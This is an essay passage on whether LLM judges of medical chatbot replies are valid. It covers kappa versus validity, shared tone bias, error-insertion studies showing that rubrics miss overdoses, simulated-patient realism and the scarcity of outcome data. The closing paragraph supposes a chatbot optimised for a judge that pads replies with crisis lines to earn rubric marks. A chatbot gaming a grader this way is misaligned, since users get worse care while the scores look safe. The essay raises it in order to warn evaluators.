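A judge can agree perfectly with clinicians and still lack clinical validity. Suppose ten of 100 replies recommend a wrong dose. The clinicians, reading quickly, flag six of the ten, and the judge flags the same six. Their scores match on all 100 replies, so kappa is 1 and the limits of agreement have zero width. Four wrong doses still pass, and comparing the two sets of scores cannot reveal them.

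The same problem arises when both graders respond to something other than quality. Suppose the variance of each grader's scores consists of 0.5 from the quality of the care, 0.4 from a shared liking for a warm tone, and 0.1 from independent noise. If tone and quality are unrelated, the correlations are:

between judge and clinician: (0.5 + 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.90

between either grader and quality: √(0.5 / 1.0) = 0.71

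Removing the graders' shared liking for warmth would lower their agreement, with the correlation between them falling to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, but it would improve their validity, with each grader's correlation with quality rising to √0.83 = 0.91. Messick calls the variance that such a preference adds to scores construct-irrelevant variance. It is reliable, so repeating the scoring or adding graders with the same preference does not reduce it.

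In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that the surface form of an answer explains many human preferences too. Models given only the surface form of two answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Guessing would match about half. Some of this success may be legitimate, since a better answer may also be longer or better organised. But a judge could agree with people well above chance without understanding the content.

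Chen and colleagues therefore require a valid judge to give the same verdict after an edit that leaves the quality unchanged, and a different verdict after a small edit that alters it. For a medical judge, rewording a safe reply should not affect the score, but changing a dose from 5 mg to 500 mg should. This check needs no clinician scores, because the person who makes the edit knows what changed.

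Agreement among several LLM judges is even weaker evidence. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying ambiguities in a rubric would bring the judges' scores closer to human scores. They split each rubric into separate clauses, found those on which five LLM judges disagreed most, and had another LLM rewrite them. They gave that LLM the judges' disagreements but no human scores.

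On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Han and Kim note that they ran no equivalence tests, so this doesn't prove that nothing changed, but the interval makes a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely. They suggest that the rewriting model may have interpreted an ambiguous clause differently from the experts.

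On HealthBench's medical conversations, by contrast, the rewritten rubric did not detectably improve agreement among the judges or between the judges and physicians. The researchers had rewritten only five of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the test items, so they could have missed a small benefit. The study is therefore evidence that LLM judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people, but that evidence comes only from news summaries.

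Clinicians can also agree for reasons unrelated to quality. All six in the VERA-MH study worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and received training and feedback on the rubric. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated their agreement. A judge that matched them could have reproduced one company's approach to risk.

### A rubric without the item that matters

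Clinicians may know that an answer is wrong and still give it full marks if the rubric has no item for the error. Messick uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for an assessment that leaves out an important part of what it is supposed to measure. Studies that measure agreement item by item, as *JHealthBench-L* did, cannot detect a missing item.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, looked for such gaps by inserting errors into medical answers. OpenAI's o3 first answered questions from three benchmarks with written rubrics (HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench). Another LLM then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. An LLM judge scored the original and altered answers on the benchmark's rubric.

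On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original. The researchers calculated how often the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A rubric that always penalised the error would get 1, and one that could not distinguish the versions would get 0.5. HealthBench did best, at only 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5.

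Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the inserted error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about the importance of wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors that the rubrics detected least often. Rubric writers can foresee that a reply about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but they can't list every number that a chatbot might get wrong.

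A better judge would solve only part of this problem. When two other LLMs graded a set of the HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result. A clinician who applied the rubric strictly would also give tied scores, so the judge and the clinician could agree perfectly even when neither score reflected an overdose.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added an item for each type of error, which considerably improved detection of some types, to 91% for invented evidence and 62% for wrong treatments. But the new items specified exactly what to look for, and the judge often flagged real studies as invented. The second remedy checked each claim in an answer against search results. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags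 may have been correct. A developer could use such a check to choose answers for a clinician to read, though many of those answers would be acceptable.

To find items missing from the rubric, researchers could ask clinicians to score each response and then give a separate overall verdict on whether it is safe to send. A high rubric score with an unsafe verdict would suggest that the rubric had left something out.

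### Simulated patients and exam questions

Good scores on test cases support a claim about real care only if the test resembles real use. Cook and Hatala call this inference from test scores to real care "extrapolation". The evidence they list for it includes realistic test conditions and comparisons with real-life performance.

VERA-MH has mixed evidence of the first kind. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users at 3.43 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. The researchers also told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' ratings of openness matched these instructions only 36.5% of the time, although most mismatches were by one level. The benchmark needs to reliably include users who only hint at their distress, because they are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

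The simulations used ten user profiles, none of them under 18, and no conversation ran beyond 20 turns. Bentley and colleagues found that the judge agreed with clinicians to a similar degree regardless of how realistic the simulated user was, which supports the first link. This finding doesn't show how a chatbot would respond to a real person who returns every night for a month.

MedQADE is further from clinical practice because each question has a single gap to fill, usually with one word or a short term. A judge that marks these answers well may not detect poor advice in a long conversation. Philipp and colleagues state that agreement with their physicians is not evidence of clinical safety.

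### Clinicians as the best standard available

None of these studies measured patient outcomes. Defenders of validation against clinicians can reply that outcome data are scarce and that expert opinion is the best standard available. Bentley and colleagues take a similar view, describing expert clinicians as the current reference standard.

Data on serious outcomes are scarce. If a serious event happened to one in 1,000 users of a chatbot and a new version halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would probably have replaced both versions before the trial finished.

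Messick accepts that researchers must sometimes do without evidence about real outcomes, for example because samples are small or outcome measures are unreliable. They should then put more weight on other evidence and make a compelling argument that it justifies the intended use. Clinicians' scores can be part of that argument. They justify a claim such as "this judge scores replies to simulated users much as these clinicians do with this rubric". They may be enough for choosing between two drafts of a prompt, but they don't by themselves justify claiming that the chatbot is safe for patients.

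Some errors can also be checked against a better standard than clinicians' impressions. A developer who deliberately inserts a wrong dose knows it is wrong, whether or not a clinician notices. Later tests can confirm some diagnoses. Checking a grader against known errors and confirmed diagnoses costs much less than running a trial, so a lack of outcome data is no reason to omit these checks.

The scarcity of outcome data does not justify relying on tests of means and variances. Once clinicians and the judge have scored the same responses, the developer can use those scores to calculate agreement on individual responses and the share of dangerous responses the judge caught, without taking more of the clinicians' time.

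Where outcome data exist, they can show that a measure is a poor choice even if it looked good on every earlier link. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it produces many false alarms and unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. It remains useful for monitoring men after treatment.

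An LLM judge's score could have similar side effects once developers optimise chatbots for it. A chatbot might learn to add a crisis line and a disclaimer to every sad message, which would earn marks on a safety rubric but might discourage some users from saying more. A hospital could look for such effects without a large trial by tracking how often users leave after a safety message, or by asking a sample of users whether they sought the help the chatbot recommended.
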